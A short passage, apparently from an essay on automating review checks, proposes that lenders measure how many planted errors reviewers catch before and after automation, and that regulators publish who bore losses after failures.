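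A lender could use the same approach, measuring how many planted errors its reviewers catch before and after it automates, along with any change in borrowers' costs and in wrongly refused loans. This would quantify both the lost protection and the benefits to others. After a serious failure, a regulator could also publish who bore the losses, which checks had missed the problem, and whether the firm had recently removed any other checks.
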